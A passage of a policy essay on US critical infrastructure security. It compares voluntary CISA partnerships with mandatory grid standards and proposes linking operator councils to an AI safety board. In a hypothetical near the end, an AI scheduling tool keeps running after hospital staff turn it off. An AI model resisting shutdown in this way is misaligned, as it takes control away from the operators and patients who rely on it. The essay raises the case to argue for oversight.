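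CISA's newest channel also favours large companies. In November 2026, the agency said it had picked about 100 companies for talks on hardening their systems. It chose companies whose services matter most to the country and which foreign hackers also seem to value (Starks, 2026, *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements*). This is a sensible use of a depleted staff. Nick Andersen, the agency's acting director, said that talking to a port also means talking to its energy and telecommunications providers, which could bring in some smaller companies. However, the talks seem to be about each company's own defences, and they give nobody a vote on policy.

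### Did the councils improve security?

After almost twenty years, the government could not say how well the partnership had worked. Humphreys (2019) told Congress in *Critical Infrastructure* that CISA and its predecessors had been unable to supply reliable data on whether their programmes led companies to invest in national resilience. In 2026, the Congressional Research Service still found no comprehensive data on how many companies took part in the councils. It described the evidence on partnerships as mixed, since some initiatives had attracted little interest while others seemed to have helped build active communities.

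Reviews of the agencies were more critical. GAO auditors found that operators in most sectors had trouble working with CISA, including slow replies and inconsistent information sharing, according to Defense Daily's *Critical Infrastructure Stakeholders Cite Challenges In Working With CISA, GAO Reports*. CSC 2.0 (2023), which continues the work of a congressional cybersecurity commission, concluded that gradual reforms were not improving the sector risk management agencies enough. These criticisms concern the government's side of the partnership, so they aren't evidence that operators' advice lacked value.

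There is also reason to expect voluntary cooperation to fall short, because operators may bear only part of the losses when their systems fail. In January 2019, a fire at a gas pumping station in rural Michigan cut supplies on the coldest day of the year. The governor had to ask residents to turn down their heating, and carmakers temporarily closed plants. The gas company paid for its damaged equipment and lost business, but much of the harm fell on others.

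A company that weighs only its own losses will spend too little on preventing such events. Suppose a failure has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cost a utility $5 million and everyone else $50 million. Preventing it would save the utility an average of $100,000 a year and save everyone, including the utility, $1.1 million. A safeguard that costs $300,000 a year is worth buying, but the utility would lose money on it. A council can tell the utility about the risk but can't change that calculation, so somebody has to require the safeguard or help pay for it. The OECD similarly found in 2019 that voluntary partnerships do not necessarily give companies enough reason to invest.

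### Binding rules for the grid, mostly voluntary security for water

Comparing the American power grid with the country's water systems shows what binding rules can add. After a blackout in 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, Congress provided for mandatory reliability standards for the bulk power grid (large power stations and high-voltage lines). The standards now cover cybersecurity. The federal government has relied mainly on advice and voluntary cooperation for water systems.

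| | Bulk power grid | Drinking water |
|---|---|---|
| What must operators do? | Meet detailed cybersecurity standards | Assess their risks and write an emergency plan, if they serve more than 3,300 people |
| Who writes the rules? | Industry experts draft standards and industry votes on them; a federal regulator approves them or sends them back | Congress requires the assessments, but each utility decides which safeguards to adopt |
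| Who checks? | An industry-funded body and its regional partners audit companies | Utilities certify their own assessments; the Environmental Protection Agency can inspect |
| What can follow a failure? | Fines that can exceed $1 million a day for each violation | Mostly orders to comply, with smaller fines possible |

The standards have had an effect. In 2019, the grid's standards body fined one power company $10 million for 127 security violations, without publicly naming it. In 2024, by contrast, the Environmental Protection Agency reported that more than 70% of the water systems it had recently inspected were violating even the basic requirements for assessments and plans, and that some had never changed default passwords.

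This comparison does not prove that binding rules caused the difference. Grid companies are mostly larger and richer than water utilities, and the inspected water systems were not a random sample. A fine for 127 violations also shows that a company can ignore mandatory standards for a long time. GAO found in 2019 that the grid standards did not fully match federal cybersecurity guidance, and that the regulator had not considered a coordinated attack on many smaller sites when deciding which sites had to meet the full requirements. Compliance can also leave engineers documenting an old safeguard when they should be installing a better one.

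The chemical industry might offer a cleaner test. Congress let mandatory anti-terrorism standards for chemical plants expire in July 2023, after the House had voted 409 to 1 to extend them. CISA asked plants to keep their safeguards voluntarily, and its inspectors initially stayed on as advisers. Because the staff remained, comparing plants before and after the expiration would isolate the effect of the rules better than the closure of CIPAC isolates the effect of private meetings.

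Power companies cooperate with government through a sector council and must also follow standards that they help write. The regulator can order a new standard on a subject but can't simply write it, so operators keep considerable power over the details. This invites regulatory capture, but the drafts and the regulator's decisions are mostly public, and the standards are enforceable. Some water utilities want a similar system, and their largest association has backed a bill to create a standards body for water modelled on the grid's.

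Mandatory reporting could also give officials some of the information that now depends on operators' trust. A 2022 law will require many operators to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, once the agency finishes the rule. Officials would then hear about an AI agent's attack on a waterworks even if the utility was uncomfortable discussing it in a council meeting. They would still need the council for information about weaknesses that attackers had not yet exploited.

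### A council, a seat on the AI board, or both?

In their own council, operators can discuss weaknesses that they would not reveal in front of competitors' suppliers, journalists or an AI developer's chief executive. The council also includes more kinds of operator than a general AI board, because a board of 35 people can't represent all 16 critical infrastructure sectors in any depth. But no member of an operators' council is accountable for the AI model, and members mostly share the same interests on new mandates.

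On a general AI board, by contrast, operators can question developers, and civil society members can question both. However, the two or three operators on such a board would know little about most other sectors and would be careful about what they said.

AI security probably needs both an advisory board and sector councils, with a formal link between them. The Homeland Security AI board and CIPAC existed at the same time, and the Congressional Research Service describes the board as working under CIPAC. But the board's published list identified members by company or office, not as council delegates. An airline's chief executive on the board, for example, had no evident duty to ask the water council what it wanted to know.

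If the operator councils were properly linked to the AI board, they would elect a few delegates to it, including at least one from a small utility. If hospitals told their council in private that an AI scheduling tool kept working in the background after staff turned it off, the delegates could ask the board to recommend a reliable off switch without naming any hospital. The developer would have to answer in front of the other members. The board would then publish the request, the answer and its advice, while keeping the weaknesses secret.

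The arrangement has drawbacks. FDD warns that extra councils can burden companies with few staff, and a town water department can hardly attend two sets of meetings, so its association might have to send a delegate. Developers may also refuse to answer, since neither body could compel them. Operators would gain a second channel to the government that their customers lack, which is a good reason to give consumer and patient groups seats on the AI board at the same time.
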